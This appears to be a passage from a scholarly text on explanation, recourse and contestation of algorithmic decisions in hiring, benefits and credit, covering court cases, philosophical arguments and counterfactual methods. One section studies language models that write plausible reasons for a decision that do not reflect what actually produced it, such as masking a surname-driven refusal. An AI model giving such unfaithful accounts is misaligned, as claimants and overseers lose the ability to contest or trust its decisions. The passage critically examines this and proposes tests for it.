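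The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

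Workday also argues that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This proves little, because most applications fail anyway. If a feature cut older applicants' chances of an interview from 5 in 100 to 2 in 100, they would lose more than half their interviews, but nearly all their applications would fail with or without it. Detecting the difference requires comparing rates, which the plaintiffs have not done for age because, according to Workday, their expert had no age data to analyse.

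If Workday wins, the 15,000 applicants will have to sue individually. Each will need to show that the software scored or screened their application, and rejected applicants can rarely tell whether it did.

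## Explanation: what the decision-subject is owed

A job applicant who can't tell whether software screened him is even less likely to know why it rejected him. An explanation is the information a decision-subject gets about why the decision came out as it did. Organisations often offer something else and call it an explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether people have a right to an explanation.

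### What an agency could tell a claimant

The agency could give three kinds of explanation to the woman who lost her benefits because a system mistook her lodger for a partner. It could describe the system's general method, which is to compare the ages, addresses and bank records of people who live together and estimate whether they are a couple. It could give the reasons for its decision about her, which were that the lodger is about her age and pays money into her account every month. Or it could defend its use of the system on the grounds that the system makes fewer mistakes than officials did.

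The reasons for her own refusal help her most, because she can reply that the monthly payments are rent. The general description might at least let her guess what went wrong. The defence of the system doesn't help her, because even if 95 of every 100 refusals are correct, she can't tell whether hers is one of the other five. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call such a defence "justification", because it concerns the use of a model on everybody rather than one person's result. They leave producing it to experts, since few decision-subjects could test a model's reliability themselves.

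Access to one's own data is different from an explanation of the decision. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, imagines a lender that trains a model on 500 facts about each of 100,000 people, including their groceries, music playlists and arrests. If an applicant called Alice can inspect her file, she may find an arrest that wasn't hers, but the file won't show whether her playlist counted against her.

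### Vredenburgh's argument

In 2009 Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools, and it introduced a complex, proprietary model that rated teachers and helped to decide whom to fire. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The right to explanation*, turns that complaint into an argument:

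1. A right restricts what decision-makers may do. To count as one, the restriction must protect an important, widely shared interest against a standing threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and cost no more than everyone could reasonably accept.
2. People have an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to put their interests and values to decision-makers and to plan their conduct around the rules.
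3. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because the power of such institutions is legitimate and fair only if people can follow the rules and correct mistakes.
4. Secrecy and complexity threaten the interest, whether they come from software or from a bureaucracy.
5. People cannot advocate for themselves without knowing which rules apply to them and why.
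6. Decision-makers can provide this information at a tolerable cost.
7. People therefore have a right to it.

Self-advocacy in the second premise means being able to influence the rules, meet them, and hold someone to account for misapplying them. Each ability requires different information. To comment on a proposed benefits rule, a claimant needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To challenge a refusal under that rule, she needs to know the rule and the main reasons for applying it to her. To qualify for a loan, an applicant needs to know what the lender rewards and what tends to produce it.

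One objection to the fifth premise is that evidence of unfairness would be enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, used this small piece of evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't see what was wrong with the test. She is surely right, but her reply supports giving people a lawyer at least as strongly as it supports giving them an explanation, and her final proposal includes both.

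The sixth premise is the hardest to defend. A short explanation may leave out what mattered, and a complete one may be too complicated to use. Tailoring an explanation to each person would avoid both problems but cost too much. She argues that decision-makers usually owe people only a high-level account of the rules, along with free help from experts in using it.

Her best example is Robodebt, an Australian system meant to identify people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. The system averages this to $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had no work and rightly claimed benefits, so it sends him a debt notice. Once he knows the general method, he can find the mistake with his own payslips, without anyone having to reconstruct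 how his particular notice came about.

A model with hundreds of inputs can't be stated in one sentence, as Robodebt's formula could. For such models, *The Right to Explanation* suggests building a simpler model that gives nearly the same results and explaining that one. If the two models agree in 95 of every 100 cases, the five where they differ are likely to be unusual, and people with unusual circumstances often have the most reason to object. Vredenburgh accepts that some processes will still be hard to explain. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or withholds entitlements, she would forbid a process so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. When it awards competitive benefits, such as jobs, she would allow vaguer explanations if all the competitors can use them equally well.

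### Duties of consideration and public power

An explanation might matter even to someone who never uses it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, which involves how they handle evidence and how they act on it. An opaque system can lead them to violate this duty. A bank that doesn't know what its model relies on can't rule out that the model ignores relevant evidence or uses facts that no lender should use. The bank may then have wronged an applicant even if he was a bad risk and never asked for reasons.

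Vredenburgh's right to explanation gives the applicant information, while a duty of consideration applies first to the bank's own conduct, so even a clear refusal letter wouldn't make up for a careless decision. But a bank could consider an applicant carefully and tell him nothing, so the duty alone may not get him the information he needs to object.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, is mainly concerned with what the powerful owe to the public. His argument runs roughly as follows:

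1. AI systems give some people more power over others.
2. Good results alone do not normally make such power permissible. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it.
3. Their right to exercise it comes from the community's authorisation.
4. A community cannot control or authorise power properly unless its members can find out how it is used.
5. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions to any reasonably competent citizen.

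To support the fourth premise, Lazar imagines a town that picks 1,000 special litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. He can't prove he is a constable, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority over you.

One could object that results matter more than explanations, since most patients would choose a drug that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar answers that drugs are a special case, because trials can verify that they work and doctors mostly want what their patients want. A benefits agency under pressure to save money doesn't share the claimant's interests in the same way, and nobody can easily run a trial to find out who is really living with a partner.

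Since the duty Lazar describes is owed mainly to the community, an agency can largely fulfil it by showing that its system as a whole follows the right rules. It could even explain its fraud checks to elected representatives in private, so that cheats don't learn how to avoid them. That would reveal an unlawful rule like Robodebt's, but it wouldn't tell the woman with the lodger why she lost her money. Lazar's argument also applies less strongly to a bank. Private companies often exercise power only with the community's permission rather than in its name, and he accepts that the full procedural standards may not apply in such cases.

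### Objections to the right

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that people demand too much transparency from algorithms because they overestimate how much they get from humans. For example, a loan officer may refuse an applicant because she dislikes his accent, yet sincerely believe she did so because of his debts. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject a general right to an explanation, arguing that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

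Vredenburgh can reply that her argument applies to human decisions too. She opens with Kafka's Josef K., whom a human bureaucracy arrests and executes without ever telling him the charge. Human institutions also explain themselves more than the objection suggests. American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and British employers must give reasons for a dismissal if the worker asks. Lazar adds that an institution doesn't have to read anyone's mind to show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated like cases alike.

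Others defend the double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One plausible reason is scale, since many institutions may use the same flawed model.

The philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that opaque systems can supply the explanations people want. People seek explanations to check that a decision was fair, to pursue their own goals or to spot harm to society. She argues that an explanation has to identify what made the difference to the decision, in a way that suits the person's purpose.

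Finding what made the difference can be hard even when the model is simple. Suppose an applicant needs a score of 0.60 to get a loan and scores 0.58, and he has two old debts that each lower his score by 0.015. Without one of the debts he would score 0.595 and still be refused, so neither debt made the difference by itself. Without both he would score 0.61 and get the loan. A program that changes one fact at a time would miss this. A program could check every pair, but a file of 100 facts has 4,950 pairs, and several may matter. Someone then has to choose which true explanation to give him, and the best choice depends on whether he wants to dispute the debts or pay them off.

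Taylor recommends judging systems by their outcomes instead. In 2020, for example, British schools replaced exams with calculated grades during the pandemic, and pupils at underperforming schools lost out. Anyone could see that pattern in the results without examining the model. Outcome checks are a good way to find a bad system, but they are a poor way to correct a single decision, because a pupil can't tell from the pattern whether her own grade is wrong. They therefore work better as a supplement to individual explanations than as a replacement.

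Even a correct explanation may be useless to the person who receives it. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that interpreting algorithmic explanations takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which most people lack. An applicant told that the length of his credit history "contributed −0.04" may well think he should close his oldest account, which could shorten his history and lower his score further.

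Vredenburgh's free experts are meant to address this problem. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate". A caseworker could once have told them they had missed a signature, but now they had nobody to call. Experts also see many cases. A woman with a lodger may take her refusal for a one-off mistake, but an expert who has met 40 such women will suspect the system. Providing experts seems to meet the objection, but it makes the right partly a right to help, and someone has to pay for that help.

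### A phone contract in Vienna

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from a phone contract worth €10 a month. A mobile operator refused the contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When CK asked the agency how it had assessed her, it sent her a score that implied very good credit and said it had weighted certain facts about her equally.

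Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose more, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. The agency lost in 2019 but gave CK nothing further. When the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, CK challenged the refusal in a Viennese court, which referred the case to the EU Court.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is "a genuine right to an explanation", and that its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how.

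Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must still provide an explanation when the process is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, an approach known as counterfactual explanation. The agency must also explain any difference between the good score it sent her and the bad one that led to the refusal.

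The Viennese court's expert had wanted much more, including the formula, the value CK received for each factor and a year's worth of other people's scores, so that she could check the agency's account. It was reasonable to doubt that account, since it seemed to be false. The Court instead gives the checking to a regulator or a court. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to one of them, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever it would put a trade secret at risk.

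A European judge can therefore inspect the sort of material that the Wisconsin justices never saw when they ruled on COMPAS. But the process is slow. The EU judgment came more than five years after the agency had lost in the Austrian court, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### Article 86 and assisted decisions

The right to an explanation in *CK* applies only if the decision was solely automated, so it ordinarily gives nothing to an applicant whose file a loan officer has properly weighed. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills that gap. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that Article 86 covers systems that assist a human, including those that help judges research the facts and the law.

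Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about her on the output of a system on the act's list of high-risk uses, with minor exceptions. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the postponement of the act's high-risk rules affects when it starts to apply.

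For a bank that built its own model, the two rights divide the cases like this:

| What happens at 0.58 | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| The officer weighs the file and is free to lend | Normally no right to an explanation | Right to an explanation |
| The officer signs the refusal without reading the file | Right to an explanation | Applies only to what the GDPR leaves out |
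| The software refuses on its own | Right to an explanation | Applies only to what the GDPR leaves out |

The list includes hiring, public benefits, education and creditworthiness, but not tenant screening as such. It also leaves out systems that only do preparatory work without materially influencing the outcome, unless they profile people.

The content of the right is also uncertain. The officer might explain that she gave the score considerable weight and that two missed payments also worried her. This describes the system's role and the main elements of her decision, but not how the model produced the score of 0.58. If courts accept such an answer, an applicant could learn less about the score when a human weighs it than when software acts on it alone. He might learn more by arguing, as in the SCHUFA case, that the officer drew so strongly on the score that it was itself the decision.

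### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write reasons for every case, while credit scores and risk ratings come without any. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and gives specific reasons for its classification. They distinguish faithful explanations, which show how a system reached its output, from merely plausible ones.

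When a language model gives reasons for a decision, it is generating more text, and nothing guarantees that those reasons match what produced the decision. Suppose the benefits agency's model refuses a claim and generates a letter stating that the claimant shares a bank account with the man at her address. The shared account may have caused the refusal, but the letter would be the same if her surname had caused it and the model had then generated a more acceptable reason from the file.

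Unfaithful reasons are at most an argument for the decision, since they don't explain why it came out as it did. They probably don't satisfy the EU Court either, since it requires the principles "actually applied". Humans also give unfaithful reasons, as the judges in the war crimes experiment did when they left out their sympathy for the defendant. But people who give a reason in public often feel bound to follow it in the next case, and a model has no such tendency unless someone builds it in.

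The agency can test for faithfulness. It could take 100 refusals in which the model cited a shared bank account, delete the account from each file and run the model again. If 90 of the claims still fail, the account probably mattered less than the letters implied, though it may still have been relevant, because some of those files could contain a second good reason for refusal. Changing only the surname, as in the test for tracking, would show whether the surname had affected the decision.

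An unfaithful reason, one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision, can still help a claimant if the agency has to stand by it. American courts have long reviewed an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, a rule known from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Under such a rule, if an agency refuses a woman's claim because she has a shared account, she can defeat the refusal by proving that she doesn't, even if the model relied on something else. The agency can't defend the refusal in court with a better reason.

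That protects her against a false reason, but not against a true one that the model applies selectively. Suppose 100 claimants with foreign surnames and 100 others all have the same minor gap in their paperwork. The model refuses 30 of the first group and 15 of the second. All 45 refusal letters give the gap as the reason, which is accurate and lawful, so no claimant could detect the bias from her own letter. To find it, someone has to compare the two groups, including the 155 people who were paid despite the gap.

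## Recourse and contestation: changing the next decision or the last one

An applicant who knows why a bank refused him a loan can try to qualify next time, or he can argue that the bank should have lent to him this time. Recourse means the steps he can take to get a better decision in future, if he accepts that the past one was correct. Contestation is a demand, backed by grounds, that the bank review the past decision and change it. Choosing the wrong one can waste the applicant's time and effort. For example, if the bank mistakenly decided that he fell below a threshold, he might work overtime for a year to reach it when he could have contested the decision.

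### One refusal, two remedies

Suppose the bank's model is a simple formula, with income in thousands:

score = 0.44 + 0.004 × income − 0.03 × missed payments

The applicant earns 50,000 and his file shows two missed payments. His score is 0.44 + 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.58, and the bank lends at 0.60 or above.

If the file is right, he needs another 5,000 of income, which would bring his score to 0.44 + 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.60. His recourse is to get a rise or a second job. But if he made one of those payments on time and a clerk recorded it as missed, his score should have been 0.44 + 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.61, and he can demand the loan now without earning more.

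The bank's file looks the same in both situations, so the bank cannot tell them apart, and the applicant can do so only if someone shows him the file.

### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation describes how the facts would have to differ for a model to give another result, for example, "With an income of 55,000, you would have got the loan." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give people these explanations after every automated decision. They hoped this would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, without the organisation having to reveal how its model works.

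To produce one, a program keeps the model *f* fixed and looks for an altered set of facts *x*′ that would give the desired score *y*′ while staying close to the person's real facts *x*. It minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term is large when the altered facts produce a score far from the desired one, and *d* is the distance between the altered facts and the real ones. The program raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to the desired one.

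The answer depends heavily on how the programmer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that fact in the population (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. Suppose the spread is 10 for income, in thousands, and 1 for missed payments. Raising the applicant's income by 5 is then a distance of 0.5 and removing a missed payment is a distance of 1, so the program reports the income change, which is smaller. If the spread of incomes were 4, the income change would be a distance of 1.25, and the program would report the missed payment instead. The applicant gets a hint that his file contains a mistake only if the program reports the missed payment.

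Counterfactuals can also expose a model's reliance on something it should not use. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. These included changing race to white for the Black students, but never involved race for the white students. If the smallest change includes race, the prediction depends on race. But the prediction may still depend on race when the smallest change doesn't include it, because changing something else may be a smaller change.

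Nobody can act on advice to be white, or to be younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restrict the search to changes a person could make. For someone with facts *x*, they look for the action *a* that solves

minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

where *A*(*x*) is the set of actions open to that person. He may gain a degree but not lose one, for example, and he can't change his age. For models that add up weighted factors, as the bank's formula does, their program either finds the cheapest action or proves that none exists.

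That proof can reveal a rule that leaves some applicants without recourse. Suppose the bank also deducts 0.30 from the score of anyone who has ever defaulted on a loan. A person with an income of 50,000, no missed payments and one default twenty years ago scores 0.34. He would need an income of 115,000 to qualify, so he has no recourse at this bank unless he can more than double his pay. If the bank counted only defaults in the past five years, he would qualify today.

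Ustun and colleagues found the same problem in real credit data covering 30,000 people. They trained a series of models, pushing each one harder than the last to use few factors. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to notice the effect on recourse. When pushed hard, the models left some people with no recourse at all, partly because the models relied on whether a person had ever defaulted. Recourse also became harder for those who still had it. The researchers measured difficulty by how far a person must move in the population's ranking on some factor, and for the median person this rose from 20 percentiles to 39.

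Another experiment left people under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult then had to move 66 percentiles to get approval, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

A change that raises an applicant's score may not improve their ability to repay. One list of options in Ustun and colleagues' paper, for a 28-year-old, includes increasing the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. No sensible adviser would recommend that, even if it raises the score. Good recourse has to improve the applicant's prospects of repaying as well as the score. Otherwise, the bank may approve a loan that later goes bad, leaving the applicant worse off than if it had refused them again.

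### The moral case for recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from the fact that people make long plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family. Software and bureaucracies now control many of those steps, and one refusal can make the rest of the plan fail. In a New Jersey study they cite, 42 percent of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs. A person can sensibly make such plans only if she can trust that there will be some way to put right a decision that goes against her.

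On this view, recourse is valuable because people can rely on it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that a friend helps you now and would still help you if things went badly. Recourse similarly benefits people who have never been refused a loan, because they can plan without fear. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also make a Kantian argument that dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, which recourse protects.

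The argument supports much more than a letter stating a target income. If the bank raises its threshold to 0.62 while the applicant is earning his extra 5,000, his new score of 0.60 will still be too low. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that advice should either stay valid or carry an expiry date, so that anyone who follows it in time gets the loan even if the rules have become stricter. The advice would then commit the bank, so the bank will want to keep the period short.

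They also worry about advice that is too demanding. A would-be pilot with poor eyesight might qualify only after risky surgery, and suggesting it could make her feel that she has only herself to blame. They would tell her plainly that the change is probably too burdensome. *From Explanation to Recommendation* arrives at a similar concern by treating recourse as a recommendation and judging it by the capability approach, which focuses on the real options people have.

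One could object that focusing on recourse distracts from poverty, which makes a single refusal so dangerous, and gives people with the least time another chore. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that societies can work on both recourse and poverty, and that the wealthy already have recourse, for instance by paying a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket. The reply is fair, but it doesn't make recourse less work for people with little time.

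Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that explanations aimed at recourse invite manipulation and should aim at understanding instead. The bank in the example could easily manipulate applicants because it chooses which advice to give. If it always tells people to earn more and never mentions missed payments, few of them will check whether the recorded missed payments are real.

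Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a notice that serves both recourse and contestation. The institution describes a profile that would have succeeded. Anyone who already fits it can appeal, and anyone else has until a stated date to make the changes. The notice reveals an error in an applicant's record only if the profile happens to include the faulty entry. If it mentions only an income of 55,000, an applicant who earns 50,000 will look for a second job, unaware of the error.

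### What it means for a decision to be wrong

To contest the refusal, the applicant has to say what is wrong with it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a woman whose lender says it refused her because of her short credit history and high debts. She understands the decision but still has nothing to challenge it with.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to define the possible errors exactly. Adapted to the bank, their definitions distinguish three decisions about the same applicant:

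- The *normatively correct* decision follows the bank's own aim, which is to lend to people who will repay. It is to lend if he would in fact repay, and otherwise to refuse.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is the best one available from a given set of facts. It is to lend if, among people who truly share his income and payment history, the proportion who repay is at least 0.60.
- The *actual* decision is the one the bank made, using its model's estimate of that proportion and whatever its file contains.

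A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. "Normative" is slightly misleading here, since it refers to the bank's principles, good or bad.

Decisions often meet one standard but fail the other. Suppose 100 applicants each have a true 0.58 chance of repaying. The bank is epistemically correct to refuse all of them, yet 58 would have repaid, so 58 of the refusals are normatively incorrect, and nobody can tell which. A refused applicant who insists that he would have repaid is therefore probably right, but so far he has given the bank no reason to treat him differently from the other 99.

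Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker kinds of error, which concern people similar to the applicant rather than the applicant himself.

| Level | What is wrong | What might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Relevant evidence that the model never used |
| Epistemic contestability | His true record justifies a loan | Corrected data, or disagreement among equally good models |
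| "Somewhere contestability" | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | An explanation in which a factor pushes the wrong way |

### Why an odd explanation is not enough

People often hope to show that a model is flawed by finding something absurd in its explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues built such a case from a German credit dataset. Their model refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382. This seems absurd because asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, and two such similar requests should get the same answer.

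The applicant would be right that the model had made a mistake, but the mistake may not be his refusal. If both requests deserve the same answer, either the refusal at 1,344 is wrong or the approval at 1,382 would be. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with an invented model that approves a loan when it estimates the chance of repayment at above 0.50. One man's true chance of repaying is 0.20 and the model estimates 0.40, so it rightly refuses him. A slightly better-placed applicant has a true chance of 0.26 and the model estimates 0.52, so it wrongly approves her. The refused man sees that someone almost identical would get a loan, but the error he has found is her approval, and correcting it would not help him.

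They reach the same conclusion about two other common techniques. LIME estimates whether each factor raises or lowers the score for people like the applicant, and Anchors finds conditions that are nearly enough by themselves to produce the result. Even if the applicant's rule of thumb is sound, a conflict between it and either explanation shows only that there is an error in some case similar to his, not necessarily his own.

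That may still be reason enough to look at his case again. The model in the credit example was right about 68 percent of applicants, in data where 70 percent were good risks, so the bank would have been right more often by approving everybody. Freiesleben and colleagues had deliberately let the model overfit to show how explanations can clash with common sense. But a real lender that received several complaints like this one should start doubting its model.

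### Enough to reopen a case and enough to reverse it

Huang and Grote allow for that response by distinguishing two standards of evidence. Information meets the *triggering* standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that someone should review the case. It meets the *overturn* standard if it is enough to change the decision. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they include demands for review, correction or a rerun. The information therefore has to meet only the triggering standard.

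Huang and Grote's definition concerns only information, so a bank could satisfy it and then ignore every complaint. They accept that the law has to supply the rest. The lower standard is sensible for someone who has just received a refusal, because the bank holds most of the evidence and he can hardly prove his case before anyone has reviewed the file.

Even by this standard, they find that a single counterfactual often fails. To challenge his rejection, Kyle Behm, the job applicant who scored "red" on a personality test, would have needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would also have had to connect the score with his bipolar disorder and show that the disorder did not affect his work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him show this. Another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might have no such reports, so the same information might not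 be enough to support a challenge.

In another of their cases, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the prediction would change if he ate meat. Vegan diets often lack iron, which can cause fatigue, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Only someone who knows all this can see the mistake from the counterfactual.

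Sometimes discrimination shows up only when two or more features are changed together. A model might still reject an applicant if she were white, and still reject her if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. As with the applicant's two old debts, testing one feature at a time would miss this. With *n* yes-or-no features that an employer may not use, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

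People can catch some errors without a sophisticated explanation of the decision. Huang and Grote imagine a woman called Aisha whose mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual explanation would alert her to the error if it mentioned that ratio, but not if it mentioned only her savings. It would be much simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

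For the harder cases, they propose letting people query the model a limited number of times, with a caseworker's help. The applicant might enter his file with one missed payment instead of two and see the result. Choosing the queries himself protects him against a bank that picks the counterfactual most convenient for it. A caseworker who had seen similar files could tell him which queries to try first.

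The limit exists because applicants could use the answers to reconstruct the model. The bank's formula has three unknown numbers, so an applicant who sees exact scores can work out the whole formula from three queries: his real file, the same file with 1,000 more income, and the same file with one fewer missed payment. A model with hundreds of factors would take far more queries, but a thousand applicants could pool their answers. If the bank returned only "approved" or "refused", each answer would reveal less, but it would also be less useful to an honest applicant who wanted to know how close he was to approval. Caseworkers also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much it is reasonable to spend on them.

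They think that one counterfactual can be enough for a complaint: "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". That statement shows that the employer used a forbidden reason, which the applicant can object to even if she was a poor candidate. It doesn't show that the employer misjudged her abilities. Their account is therefore compatible with that of Freiesleben and colleagues, who set ethical objections of this kind aside and look only for evidence that the decision-maker got the facts or the probabilities wrong.

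### Wrong data and missing evidence

Incorrect data is the clearest of the three grounds for reversal. If the applicant proves that he missed only one payment, the bank's own model gives 0.61. The bank could then refuse him only by abandoning the model it used for the first refusal.

A correction justifies reversing a decision only if it changes the result. An applicant with an income of 45,000 and three recorded missed payments scores 0.53. If one of the three is false, his correct score is 0.56, which is still too low for approval. The bank should correct his file, but he has no grounds for having the refusal reversed. This is why Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test alternative inputs. An applicant could then see whether disputing one payment would change the result.

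A file can leave out something important even when every entry is accurate. Suppose both missed payments fell in a month when the applicant was in hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact *overruling evidence* if considering it would move his probability across the threshold. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces her early drafts and handwritten notes. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, the philosophical rule that beliefs should rest on everything one knows.

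They also offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. The result holds at a threshold of 0.50 but can fail at the bank's threshold, 0.60. Suppose 100 people each have a 0.62 chance of repaying. The bank lends to all of them, and 38 default. New evidence then splits them into 50 with a 0.58 chance and 50 with a 0.66 chance. The bank now refuses the first group, of whom 29 would have repaid, and lends to the second, of whom 17 default, so its mistakes rise from 38 to 46.

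The bank's profit nevertheless rises from 500 to 750, using the earlier figures of 100 earned on a repaid loan and 150 lost on a default. More evidence does reduce the bank's total cost of mistakes. But the gain meant refusing 29 people who would have repaid, so requiring lenders to consider all the evidence will not always help borrowers. It helps them more when they choose what to submit, because few people send in evidence against themselves, though a sensible bank will allow for that when it reads their letters.

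Weighing such evidence is also difficult. The bank's data may not include anyone whose missed payments had a medical explanation, so the bank can't tell from it how often such people repay. The applicant has to argue that the hospital stay makes enough difference, and someone at the bank has to judge whether it does. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to be a negotiation, and think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or its prediction for that person is uncertain.

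### When equally good models disagree

The remaining ground for objecting is *predictive multiplicity*, in which models that perform equally well overall give different answers about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. If the bank's developers had chosen differently, they might have produced an equally accurate model that approved the applicant. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black, Raghavan and Barocas's phrase for this, a "crisis of justifiability", because the bank seems unable to justify making him bear the consequences of one model rather than another.

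Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse him while 40 approve him. Whichever answer is epistemically correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong about him. Freiesleben and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that the chance of a randomly drawn model being wrong about a person is at least the share of models in the minority.

This result is weaker than the applicant needs, because it describes a model drawn at random before anyone knows its answer, and the bank's model has already refused him. If refusal is the right answer, the 40 models that approve him are wrong and the bank was right to refuse him. The disagreement shows that the bank's method cannot settle his case, but not that the bank decided it wrongly. Agreement proves little either, since all 100 models would refuse him if they were given the same false entry from his file.

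Whether the bank should reverse the refusal depends on how the models disagree. Suppose half of them score the applicant 0.58 and half score him 0.62, and the bank has no reason to trust one half more than the other. His average score is 0.60, at which the bank breaks even on average, so it has little excuse for refusing him.

Suppose instead that half the models score him at 0.90 and half at 0.20. The average is 0.55, and a loan at that score loses the bank 12.5 on average, so the bank should not simply approve him, but it has a strong reason to find out more. If an inquiry could establish which half is right, half the time the bank would learn that the loan is worth 75 on average, and otherwise it would refuse and lose nothing. The inquiry is therefore worth up to 37.5, compared with 2.5 when the scores are 0.58 and 0.62. The bank has good reason to reopen a case when the scores differ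 widely, and to be generous when they differ only slightly around the threshold.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) suggests that where models disagree can guide policy, for example by resolving ambiguous cases in the person's favour. That policy suits criminal justice, where defendants already get the benefit of the doubt, better than hiring, where an employer with one vacancy can favour one doubtful candidate only at another's expense. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that combining several models, and having the combination abstain in some cases, reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. A doctor can then examine the patients for whom the models give no prediction.

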